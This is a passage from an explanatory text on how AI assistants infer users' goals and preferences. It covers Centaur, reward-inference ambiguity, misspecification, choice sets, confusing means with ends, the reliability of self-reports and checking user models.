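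### A language model trained on psychology experiments

With enough data, a system might learn patterns in human choice across many tasks. Binz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They called the resulting model Centaur. Each record in the data describes the task in words and lists what one participant did.

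For participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average cross-entropy was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, while the psychologists' models gave it 57%. Centaur also predicted choices in some tasks with a new cover story or a changed structure, so it had learned more than patterns specific to each experiment.

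Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of several tasks with an order to always choose the same letter. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices fairly well. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, and to have given too little weight to the instructions.

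This objection matters more for an assistant than for a psychologist who only wants to predict the next choice in a familiar experiment. When a user's goal changes, their old choices predict their new ones less well. A model that follows the old pattern could score very well on average and still fail when the user most needs the assistant to notice the change. Most of the experiments are also short laboratory tasks with a few options at a time, unlike building a house or editing a program.

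### Participants who already had a goal

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers supplied the goal. The Minecraft players saw the house as a transparent blueprint, the Overcooked players knew that they had to deliver soup, and psychology experiments usually come with instructions. Seo and colleagues let people choose which box to fetch next, but not whether to load the truck. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts actions when it is given the person's goal. An assistant usually has to infer the goal from the person's actions.

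A model that predicts actions well from a known goal can still be poor at inferring the goal from actions. Suppose two models both give a builder's action a probability of 0.15 under the true blueprint. A test that uses only the true blueprint would score them equally on that action, with a cross-entropy of about 1.9. Under a different blueprint, the first model gives the action a probability of 0.01, while the second still gives it 0.15. With the first model, the action therefore makes the true house 15 times as likely relative to the other one, while with the second it provides no evidence about which of the two the person is building.

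Laidlaw and Dragan expect models that predict people better to also infer their rewards better, but they left this for later work. The Minecraft assistant provides some evidence, since it helped people build without ever seeing the blueprint. In simulation, it placed a quarter of the blocks correctly, which required inferring a good deal about the house.

Even there, each participant started with a complete design that the researchers had picked at random. Somebody building their own house might begin with two walls and a vague idea, then decide on a second window after seeing how dark the room is. When they build the first wall, there is no blueprint for a model to take as input or for an assistant to infer.

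## Whether behaviour alone shows what a user wants

A system could predict a user's pushes as well as anyone could and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose it has watched someone steer the arm for months and knows that they push left with probability 0.88. A user who wants the mug and has β = 1 pushes left that often. So does a user who wants the glass and has β = −1, where a negative β describes someone who reliably picks the worse action. For the glass, a left push is worth −12 and a right push −10, so

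P(left) = exp(12) / (exp(12) + exp(10)) ≈ 0.88

Each push between the two objects has the same probability under both models, so the models have the same cross-entropy on any record of those pushes, and more records of the same kind can't show which model is right. But an assistant that accepted the second model would move the arm towards the glass while the user was trying to reach the mug.

Most people would dismiss the second model as absurd. They are probably right, but nothing in the pushes rules it out.

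### Any behaviour fits any reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward function and always does what the person did. The result holds even if the system knows what the person would do in every situation, so the problem isn't a lack of data.

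An assistant can't rule out large losses by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour, and under that function the assistant loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three useless explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

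| What the user wants | How they plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every outcome has a reward of 0 | They make the same pushes whatever the rewards are |
| To make exactly the pushes they make | They do whatever is most rewarding right now |
| To avoid exactly the pushes they make | They do whatever is least rewarding right now |

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The true explanation can't be much shorter than that description, because the explanation is enough to work out the behaviour.

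We can also reverse the sign of every reward in the true explanation and have the planner reverse the signs back before planning, which leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. This adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so preferring simpler explanations can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much longer than the useless ones. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the true explanation the shortest program.

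### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

A designer who requires β to be positive makes such an assumption, which rules out the user who wants the glass and has β = −1. But the noisily rational rule also assumes that mistakes are random, which is often false.

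Another reply is to watch the user in more settings. Suppose someone moves the objects so that the mug is 5 steps to the left and the glass 10 steps to the left. The user who wants the mug still pushes left with probability 0.88, but the one who wants the glass and has β = −1 now does so with probability 0.12, so one new layout is enough to distinguish them. In 2016, Amin and Singh showed that observing a perfectly rational person in enough environments leaves only harmless ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards.

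In every layout, a user who hates holding the mug, but whose planner reverses the sign of every reward, behaves exactly like a user who wants it. Observing more layouts therefore can't distinguish the two. Assuming that people plan the same way in every task doesn't help, because the sign-reversing planner is also the same in every task.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what behaviour leaves out. Alice has strong cards, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he will win because he seems confident. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice's decision process would show which one is hers, but an observer would have to know what its steps represent in her brain. Seeing how she plays when she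 knows Bob's cards would also help, but an observer would need prior assumptions about how people act to interpret it.

### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A system that correctly assumed people underestimate how long tasks take would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that assumed people care too much about short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

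Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from tasks in which the system is told what the person wants. Their demonstrators were 12 programs that moved around small maps with rewards on some squares. One planned perfectly and five had a consistent bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the chance of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network used 7,000 maps with known rewards to learn how each demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others.

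A second method knew none of the rewards. It assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so the network started as a copy of a perfect planner and then learned the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by the reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. Averaged over the 12 demonstrators, the results were:

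| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start near optimal, then learn | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |

Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming a fixed one, but a neural network is only an approximate planner. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning, but that holds only when the exact planner's assumptions suit the demonstrator. The exact planner recovered 8.7% with the noisily rational demonstrator and averaged 71.9% across all 12 demonstrators.

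The researchers also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls of a map had changed. For the perfect demonstrator, the methods that predicted best were not the ones that knew best what it wanted:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
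| Start near optimal, then learn | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn everything, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Several moves were often equally good, which made high accuracy difficult. Even so, the last row fits the theorem. Nothing favoured the true explanation over the others, and the network found an explanation that predicted the moves well but contained almost no information about the rewards.

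No people took part in this study. The method also assumes that a person's biases are the same in the known tasks and the new ones. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Estimating β from tasks with known rewards relies on the same assumption but produces only one number.

If a system does know the bias, it can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with rewards on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the system can tell which one they prefer.

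### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

No choice rule describes people exactly, so designers need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for a system with unlimited data. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if the inferred reward function makes the same behaviour optimal as the true one, and by their stronger standard if it also ranks all other behaviour in the same order.

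The noisily rational rule meets the weaker standard if the real person is always most likely to take the best action and has some chance of taking every action. The second condition probably matters little in practice. The rule meets the stronger standard only if nothing except β is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates both results at greater length.

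A viewer might choose their favourite kind of film 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random from thrillers, comedies and horror films. If thrillers are their favourite, they watch thrillers about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%. A system that assumes noisy rationality correctly infers that the viewer likes thrillers most, but it also infers that they like comedies and horror films equally, even if they can't stand horror. This error matters only when no thrillers are available, because the system would then recommend a horror film as readily as a comedy.

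In the cup-stacking study by Kwon and colleagues, participants usually built the tower that was worth fewer points on average. If points were what they wanted, their choices would have broken even the weaker condition.

A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. The usual models also lose their guarantee under both standards if the system is wrong about the discount factor or about what the actions do. Suppose a user gets twice as much reward from a sandwich as from a biscuit, but the sandwich is 10 steps further away and each step shrinks its value by 10%. The sandwich is worth only 0.70 biscuits to them, so they take the biscuit. A system that assumes no discounting would infer that they prefer biscuits, and might hand them one when both are equally close. Skalse and Abate found the result surprising because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

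These standards are all-or-nothing, so a reward function with one small mistake fails just as a completely wrong one does. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), instead gives exact conditions for keeping the error below a chosen threshold.

#### How large the error can get

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) showed that a tiny error in the choice rule can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose a user sets a heater by turning a dial from 0 to 1, and the system uses the setting to infer how warm they like the room. The user behaves as the system assumes, except that if they like the room cold, they greatly overrate a tiny range of settings next to 1. The range can be so narrow that the user and the model hardly ever differ.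 But if the system's only observation falls in that range, it infers that the user likes the room hot.

In this construction, the user's quirk has to coincide with the data the system happens to see, which would be an unlikely coincidence in practice. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked for conditions under which small errors stay small, and proved that

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × extra cross-entropy

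The extra cross-entropy is how much worse the assumed model predicts the person than a perfect model would. The constant c is larger when the likelihood of an action changes more sharply with the reward. Under these conditions, a model that predicts people better also gives a better guarantee about what they want. For example, if c = 2 and the extra cross-entropy is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.05, so the typical error is at most about 0.22.

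The main condition is that the likelihood of each action has a single peak as the reward varies (strictly, it must be strongly log-concave). For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. Even sensible behaviour can violate this condition. On a small map in the paper, moving up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so a move up leaves two separate ranges of possible rewards.

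Hong and colleagues also assume that a system with the correct choice rule would find a single best reward function. This excludes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, so the bound applies only once some other assumption has resolved it.

They proved a similar bound for a wrong discount factor, which suggests that a small error in it need not have a large effect. But the bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, it allows an extra cross-entropy of up to 160, while guessing at random between the two actions gives a cross-entropy of only 0.69.

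The results with real behaviour were more reassuring. The researchers trained a cloned model on games of Lunar Lander played by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the player was trying to land, and its estimates became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the cloned model. However, it had only one number to infer, and every intermediate model was a mixture of near-perfect play and the correct model, whereas a designer's model could be wrong in other ways.

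### Options the user never considered

A system can have the right choice rule and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts, but the shopper never noticed it.

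Suppose the system considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the shopper likes flashy packaging, and the flashy packet is worth 2 more to them, or they want value for money, and the plain packet is worth 2 more. The shopper is noisily rational with β = 1. The probability that they buy the flashy packet depends on which packets they considered:

| Packets considered | If they like flashy packaging | If they want value | Posterior for "likes flashy packaging" |
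|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as the system assumes | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Only the flashy one, as really happened | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The purchase gives no information about what the shopper likes, yet the system puts the probability that they like flashy packaging at 88%. More data makes the error worse. If the shopper overlooks the plain packet on three trips, the probability rises to 99.8%.

If a person does something that isn't on the system's list of options, the system can notice that the list is incomplete and switch to a safe default. It gets no such warning when the list includes an option that the person overlooked.

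Freedman and colleagues simulated such mismatches by giving robots and people different lists of possible paths across grids containing lava. The mismatch usually didn't change what the robot did, and the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch. By far the largest losses came when the person's list lacked the best path and each list contained paths the other lacked. The person's choice could then look like the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot would learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

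In a separate test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so they took a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that they had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. It therefore estimated the rewards poorly and lost 0.67, on a map where reaching the goal was worth 2.

Assistance games can run into the same problem when they model the person as acting as well as possible given what they want. Suppose someone gives up on a puzzle that they can't solve without a hint. An assistant that assumes they could have solved it will infer that they didn't want to, and it won't offer a hint if doing so has even a small downside.

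### Circular preferences and the assistant's choice of question

The problem gets worse when the assistant decides which options the person sees. The user in the earlier example preferred lease summary A to B and B to C, but C to A. Suppose that when shown all three, they pick C half the time, B a third of the time and A a sixth of the time.

The assistant in this example considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, summary A is worth 0, B 10 and C 5. Under the other, B and C swap values. Showing all three summaries lowers the reward by 1 because the user has more to read. The assistant shows only B and C, because A is the worst summary under both reward functions and including it seems pointless.

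The user picks B, and the assistant concludes that B is worth 10. If the assistant had shown all three options, the user would most often have picked C, which would have supported the opposite conclusion. The assistant's choice of question therefore determined what it concluded. Because it is now confident, it has no reason to show the other pairs, which would have revealed the cycle.

The assistant followed the rules of the game correctly, but it was wrong to consider only reward functions, because none fits this user's choices. An assistant that also allowed for circular preferences would have had a reason to ask about the other pairs before settling on B.

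### Treating means as ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She makes the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she likes them, an assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

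The paper shows that even a small confusion between the two can lead to the worst possible result. Its example has three states, which could describe someone applying for grants. On most days, no grant is open and the reward is 0. A grant opens after 100 days on average, and the person spends an unpleasant day applying, for a reward of −1. The next day they receive the grant, worth 100, and the wait starts again. Each cycle lasts about 102 days and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per day.

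Suppose a system has learned a reward function that is correct except that it gives filling in the form a reward of 5, because people choose to do it whenever they can. Applying normally would earn (5 + 100) / 102, or about 1.03 per day, whereas filling in the form forever would earn 5 per day. An assistant that maximises this reward never submits the application, so by the person's own standards it earns −1 every day, which is the worst possible average.

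Standard learning from comparisons can produce this confusion. If people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the state it ends in, but the designer assumes they count only the reward, the system can learn each state's value instead of its reward. The paper proves this for comparisons between single steps from the same starting point. With longer clips, the system learns a mixture of reward and value, which the paper argues can still cause serious harm.

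The confusion would do less harm in many real tasks, because the worst outcome in this example requires both a valuable end that the person can't reach often and an unpleasant means that the assistant can repeat indefinitely. The paper also acknowledges that its exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real reward functions.

### How the four kinds of model deal with the ambiguity

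A short list of goals removes much of the ambiguity by assumption. If the list contains only "get the mug" and "get the glass", and β must be positive, the system cannot infer that the user wants to avoid the mug. A short list can also make other errors harmless. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions usually changes little, but if only one event earns a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which behaviour is best. Grasping the mug could be such an event.

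The user may want something that isn't on the list, such as the spoon beyond the mug. A goal may also be only a means to another. A user who fetches a key may want it only to get what is behind a door, and a system that treats the key as the goal might keep bringing them keys.

A general reward function can represent more of what people want, including trade-offs such as the one between speed and spilling coffee. But it also allows more explanations of the same behaviour, so the inferred reward depends more heavily on the assumed choice rule, discount factor and options.

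Pairwise comparisons remove most of the doubt about which options a person considered, because the system chose the two to show. A judge can still overlook something in a long answer, but is unlikely to miss an entire option. Judges are also less likely to want the opposite of what they choose, since they would have to pick the answer they like less every time. But comparisons don't show whether people value something for itself or for what it leads to. If people judge segments of behaviour by partial return, the total reward within each segment, even unlimited comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined.

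Imitation avoids the problem because it doesn't require inferring what the user wants. The network in the last row of Shah and colleagues' results predicted a demonstrator's moves better than any other method, and that might be enough for simulating a user. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that designers often want a reward function so that a system can do better than the person it learned from, or cope with a new environment. An assistant that only imitated the student would start the next paper a month before the deadline and finish late, as the student did.

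## What users can accurately report about themselves

Someone who wants the mug can produce the same record of pushes as someone who wants the glass but reliably picks the worse action. The two would presumably give different answers if the system asked which object they wanted. Asking can therefore identify a goal that behaviour leaves ambiguous, provided the person knows what they want.

A designer can check a user's answer only in a situation where a true answer and a false one would lead to different actions. If the user says they want the mug, the designer can move it to the other side of the table and see which way the user pushes. Even this check assumes that the user tends to pick the better action, because someone who wanted the mug but acted to minimise their reward would push away from it. Behaviour can be strong evidence against what people say about themselves, but it can't refute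 their answers without some assumption about how they choose.

### Why people misreport their reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often misreport the causes of their choices. In one experiment, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

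Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices as they would explain a stranger's, by naming a plausible cause. That cause is sometimes the real one, so an explanation can be correct even if the person has no special insight into it. In the experiment, position clearly influenced the group, but about a quarter of people would have picked the pair on the right by chance, so nobody can tell which shoppers were wrong about themselves.

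In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that accuracy depends on what researchers ask and when they ask it. People can report what they are attending to, especially if they speak while doing the task, because the information is still in short-term memory. When people are asked why they acted, they may never have attended to the reason, and they then have to infer it. The shoppers could probably have said which pair they were holding and how it felt, but they had no reason to think about its position in the row.

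This suggests that users can report their goals more accurately than their reward weights. A user steering the arm towards the mug is normally thinking about the mug, but may never have thought about how many extra steps they would accept to save a drop of coffee, even if their choices fit such a rate. This is an inference, because neither Nisbett and Wilson nor Ericsson and Simon compared the two kinds of report. It is consistent with older research on judgement. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people tend to overstate how much weight they give to minor factors and understate how much they rely on a few major ones.

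### The parts of a user model

#### The current goal

Researchers already rely on people to report their goals, as Seo and colleagues did when they had players label their own destinations. If a user with the joystick says they want the mug, we would expect them to stop steering once the gripper holds it. If they carry on towards the glass, they were wrong about what they wanted, changed their mind, or wanted both.

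A correct answer can still leave out what the goal is for. A user may say they want a key when they only want what is behind the door. They can probably report that purpose too, because opening the door is part of a plan they have in mind, unlike the position of a pair of stockings. The system could ask, "If the door were already open, would you still want the key?" To check the answer, someone could open the door and see whether the user still fetches the key.

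#### Trade-off weights

Few people could state their value of w, the number of extra steps they would accept to avoid spilling one drop of coffee. A system could instead present a hypothetical choice between the gentle route and the quick one: "Would you wait six more steps to spill three drops fewer?" A yes implies that w is more than 2.

People's imagined choices can differ from their real ones. Suppose the user says they would accept three extra steps per drop. With w = 3 and β = 1, they should take the gentle route 95% of the time. If they take it on only two trips out of ten, the odds are 1 to 4, and solving exp(3w − 6) = 1/4 gives w ≈ 1.5, half of what they claimed. A designer should also check whether the stated weight predicts the user's choices better than a stranger's guess does, since otherwise the user's report has added nothing.

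#### Beliefs about the machine

People's beliefs about a robot affect which of its movements they prefer, as in the earlier example of someone who expects the arm to get stuck between two vases. The robot's questions also shape these beliefs. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might ask the user to compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. An onlooker would wrongly conclude that the robot hadn't yet learned where to stack them.

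The researchers had a robot reveal what it knew by choosing questions that varied only in the things it was unsure about. Fifty people watched videos of a robot arm learning three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, they rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 to 5. Sometimes the robot was unsure only about the height, and sometimes about both the height and the ball. In both cases, people rated its understanding lower for the preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001).

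A user's belief about the machine is unusual because the designer can check whether it is true. Habibian and colleagues tested this, but it doesn't show whether people reported their beliefs accurately, since someone can accurately report a false belief. If a user wrongly thinks that the arm can't get through a gap, the user model should include that mistake, because it affects what the user does. To judge whether a report is accurate, the designer has to compare it with the user's behaviour. Someone who says they trust the arm to cross the gap but grabs the joystick every time it gets close probably has doubts.

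#### Reliability and habits

A user can't report β directly, but they can estimate how often they push the wrong way. If they say one push in eight, the odds of a correct push are 7 to 1, and setting exp(2β) = 7 gives β ≈ 0.97. The designer can check this by asking the user to fetch a particular object and counting the wrong pushes. Ghosal and colleagues similarly estimated β from tasks with known rewards. Users will probably leave out errors they didn't notice.

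People don't notice some of their mistakes. The shopper who bought the expensive peanuts never saw the cheaper, plain packet, so they would honestly say they chose the best one available. It is better to ask them "Did you see the plain packet?" than "Did you choose well?", because the first question is about what they noticed.

Habits are hard to report for a similar reason, since people perform them with little attention. People can be wrong even about how they drive. A user may be unable to say which side of the vase they usually pass, yet recognise the habit if a screen displays it. Habits are also the easiest part of the model to check, because a log of past trips shows how often the user went left. The log is better evidence than the user's memory, but only the user can say whether they want to keep the habit.

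### How the interface changes the answers

If the way a system asks questions affects people's answers, those answers may reveal more about the interface than about the people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to make people's comparisons fit whichever formula a learning algorithm assumed. They used the van and map from the delivery study by Knox and colleagues.

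The researchers tried to move people towards one of two rules, judging clips by partial return (the money earned in the clip) or by regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible). They did so in three ways:

- **Showing the quantity.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret while people compared the clips. Nobody told them to use it.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate the quantity, practised with feedback, and then compared new clips without help. The question also changed, for example to ask which path had the highest "score so far".
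- **Rewording.** The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group instead saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage partial return, and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage regret.

A follow-up tested whether training carried over. People learned a rule with the van and then applied it to a spaceship game with a different map and different rewards. The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers had tried to influence towards that rule:

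| Change | People per group | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity had a significant effect for both rules, and so did training them in the same game (p < 0.01). In the new game, only the training in partial return still worked. Rewording had a smaller effect, and only for partial return (p < 0.05).

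The researchers also tried rewording, with ten people in each group, on a map where tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. Asking about decision-making didn't significantly increase agreement with regret. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. It had no significant effect on whether they did, but it moved their answers towards regret. Designers therefore can't assume that people will interpret a reworded question as intended.

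#### How strong the effects are

The groups were small in every experiment except the one in which people were shown the quantity. In the training experiment, each group's roughly 500 answers came from ten people. The statistical tests compared individual answers, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the p-values probably overstate how certain the results are.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded many participants who had misunderstood the task or hadn't paid attention. In the rewording experiment on the original map, they removed 33 of 60. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. Such uneven exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

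The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and tested how well the van drove with them. Showing the quantity and rewording the question on the original map generally led to better driving. So did training people in regret, but training them in partial return led to poor results in the same game, even though their answers fitted the formula better. The random clips included too few pairs in which one van had finished its trip and the other hadn't. Without such pairs, an algorithm that assumes partial return can't determine whether each step costs money or earns it, the ambiguity described earlier. The results improved when the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons of such pairs.

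#### Following a rule without agreeing with it

After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average rating was 4.2 among those trained in partial return and 6.3 among those trained in regret. Yet each group's answers matched its rule about 75% of the time, so the partial return group followed its rule about as closely as the regret group did, despite agreeing with it less often.

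In the spaceship game, people agreed more with regret than with partial return (6.6 compared with 4.8) but followed it less (73% compared with 86%), probably because regret was harder to work out. People trained in regret rated their ability to determine it at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for those trained in partial return, and found it harder to stay focused. A designer who looked only at people's choices could wrongly conclude that they disagreed with regret.

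These ratings are also weak evidence that people know how reliable they are, since the group that felt less able gave answers that matched its rule less often. But this compares two group averages, and each person rated only the rule they had learned. A designer would need to know whether the individuals who feel less able make more mistakes.

#### Why this agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a designer trains people to judge by partial return and finds that 75% of their answers match it. Training them in regret would have produced the same 75% match with regret. If training produces that figure whichever rule people used before, the result is no evidence of which rule that was. The control group is much better evidence. Without training, 69% of its answers matched regret and 54% matched partial return, which fits the earlier finding that regret describes people's comparisons better.

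The same problem can arise with the arm. If a screen displays "You are reaching for the mug", a user who was still undecided may settle on the mug partly because of the display, and then truthfully confirm it. To find out what the user wanted beforehand, the system would have to ask an open question first, or sometimes display the glass instead and count how often the user corrects it.

The experiments were meant to make people's answers easier for an algorithm to interpret, and none of this is an objection to that purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended to change how people expressed a reward function without changing the function. They could assume that it stayed the same because they had supplied it, as amounts of money that every participant had learned. When people report their own wants, training them to ignore what happens after a clip might also change what they care about.

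### Asking people to check descriptions of themselves

A system can also write down what it has inferred about someone and ask them whether it is right. This tests a user model more directly than ratings of the assistant's overall help, such as those the Minecraft builders gave. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that reads a person's emails or screenshots and produces short statements about the person, each with a confidence. A wedding invitation on the screen might lead to "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" with 0.4.

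A language model writes the statements about the user and assigns each a confidence. When new evidence arrives, the software looks up related statements and revises them. If someone glances at ice cream recipes while writing and later sends one to a colleague, the software may merge two uncertain statements into a higher-confidence one about being distracted by recipes.

Eighteen people, most of them from an academic institution, gave the software their last 200 emails. Each person then judged whether ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions were accurate. They judged 76% of the full system's statements accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence. The simpler versions did about as well (73% and 74%), but people preferred the full system's statements when they ranked the versions.

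To test the confidences, the researchers used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person calls the statement accurate and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. If the person confirms both statements about the wedding, the one about the invitation adds (1.0 − 1)² = 0 and the one about the suit adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, for an average of 0.18. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the version that revised statements without looking up related ones.

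Shaikh and colleagues call this well calibrated, and note that most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. But giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, almost the same. The confidence values were therefore only slightly more useful than the overall accuracy rate, though it helps that the most confident statements were all correct.

In a second study, five people ran the software on their own computers for five days while it took screenshots. They were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, because few others would have agreed. They judged 79% of the statements accurate, but the Brier score for the software's confidence in those statements was 0.28. This is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5, so the confidences were of little use. With only five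 people, either figure could easily change in a larger study.

#### What a confirmation proves

People confirm some statements about themselves because the statements would fit almost anyone. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same description of their character, which each student believed was personal. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. In the email study, one confirmed statement was that the participant "values their privacy", which few people would deny. All three versions used the participant's own emails, so the study can't show how many statements about somebody else the participant would also have accepted. Mixing in statements based on another participant's inbox would test this.

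People can also judge some statements better than others. Participants confirmed statements of fact, such as where they worked, without hesitation and could point to the files or websites behind them. They found it harder to explain how the software had reached statements about their feelings or priorities, though they marked many of these as correct. One person confirmed that they were unhappy with their job, and another that they put messages from their advisor before everyone else's. The second statement is easy to compare with behaviour, because the order of that person's replies is on record.

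The participant who put their advisor first was also surprised to see one of their habits reflected in the software's help. When they come across a new idea, they like to start a blank document and outline how the idea relates to their work. The software prepared such an outline without being told about the habit. Recognising a habit is easier than describing it from memory, but recognition can also make a description seem truer than it is. One participant felt "validated" by a statement about stress from unread emails, and this feeling may make people more willing to confirm such statements.

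The software also made errors that only the user could correct. From a phishing email, it inferred with fairly high confidence an interest that the recipient didn't have. Someone with only the inbox couldn't easily tell that the interest came from the sender's story, but the user can correct the error immediately. This makes asking users useful even if they sometimes confirm inferences too readily.

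### Users who don't know yet

All these checks assume that users have something to report, but a user may not yet know what they want. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The user feels that the first draft isn't right, without knowing why, and asks for "a unique tone". The chatbot asks what kind, and the user can't say. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. The user realises only after seeing both that they want an essay that reveals something personal but stays restrained.

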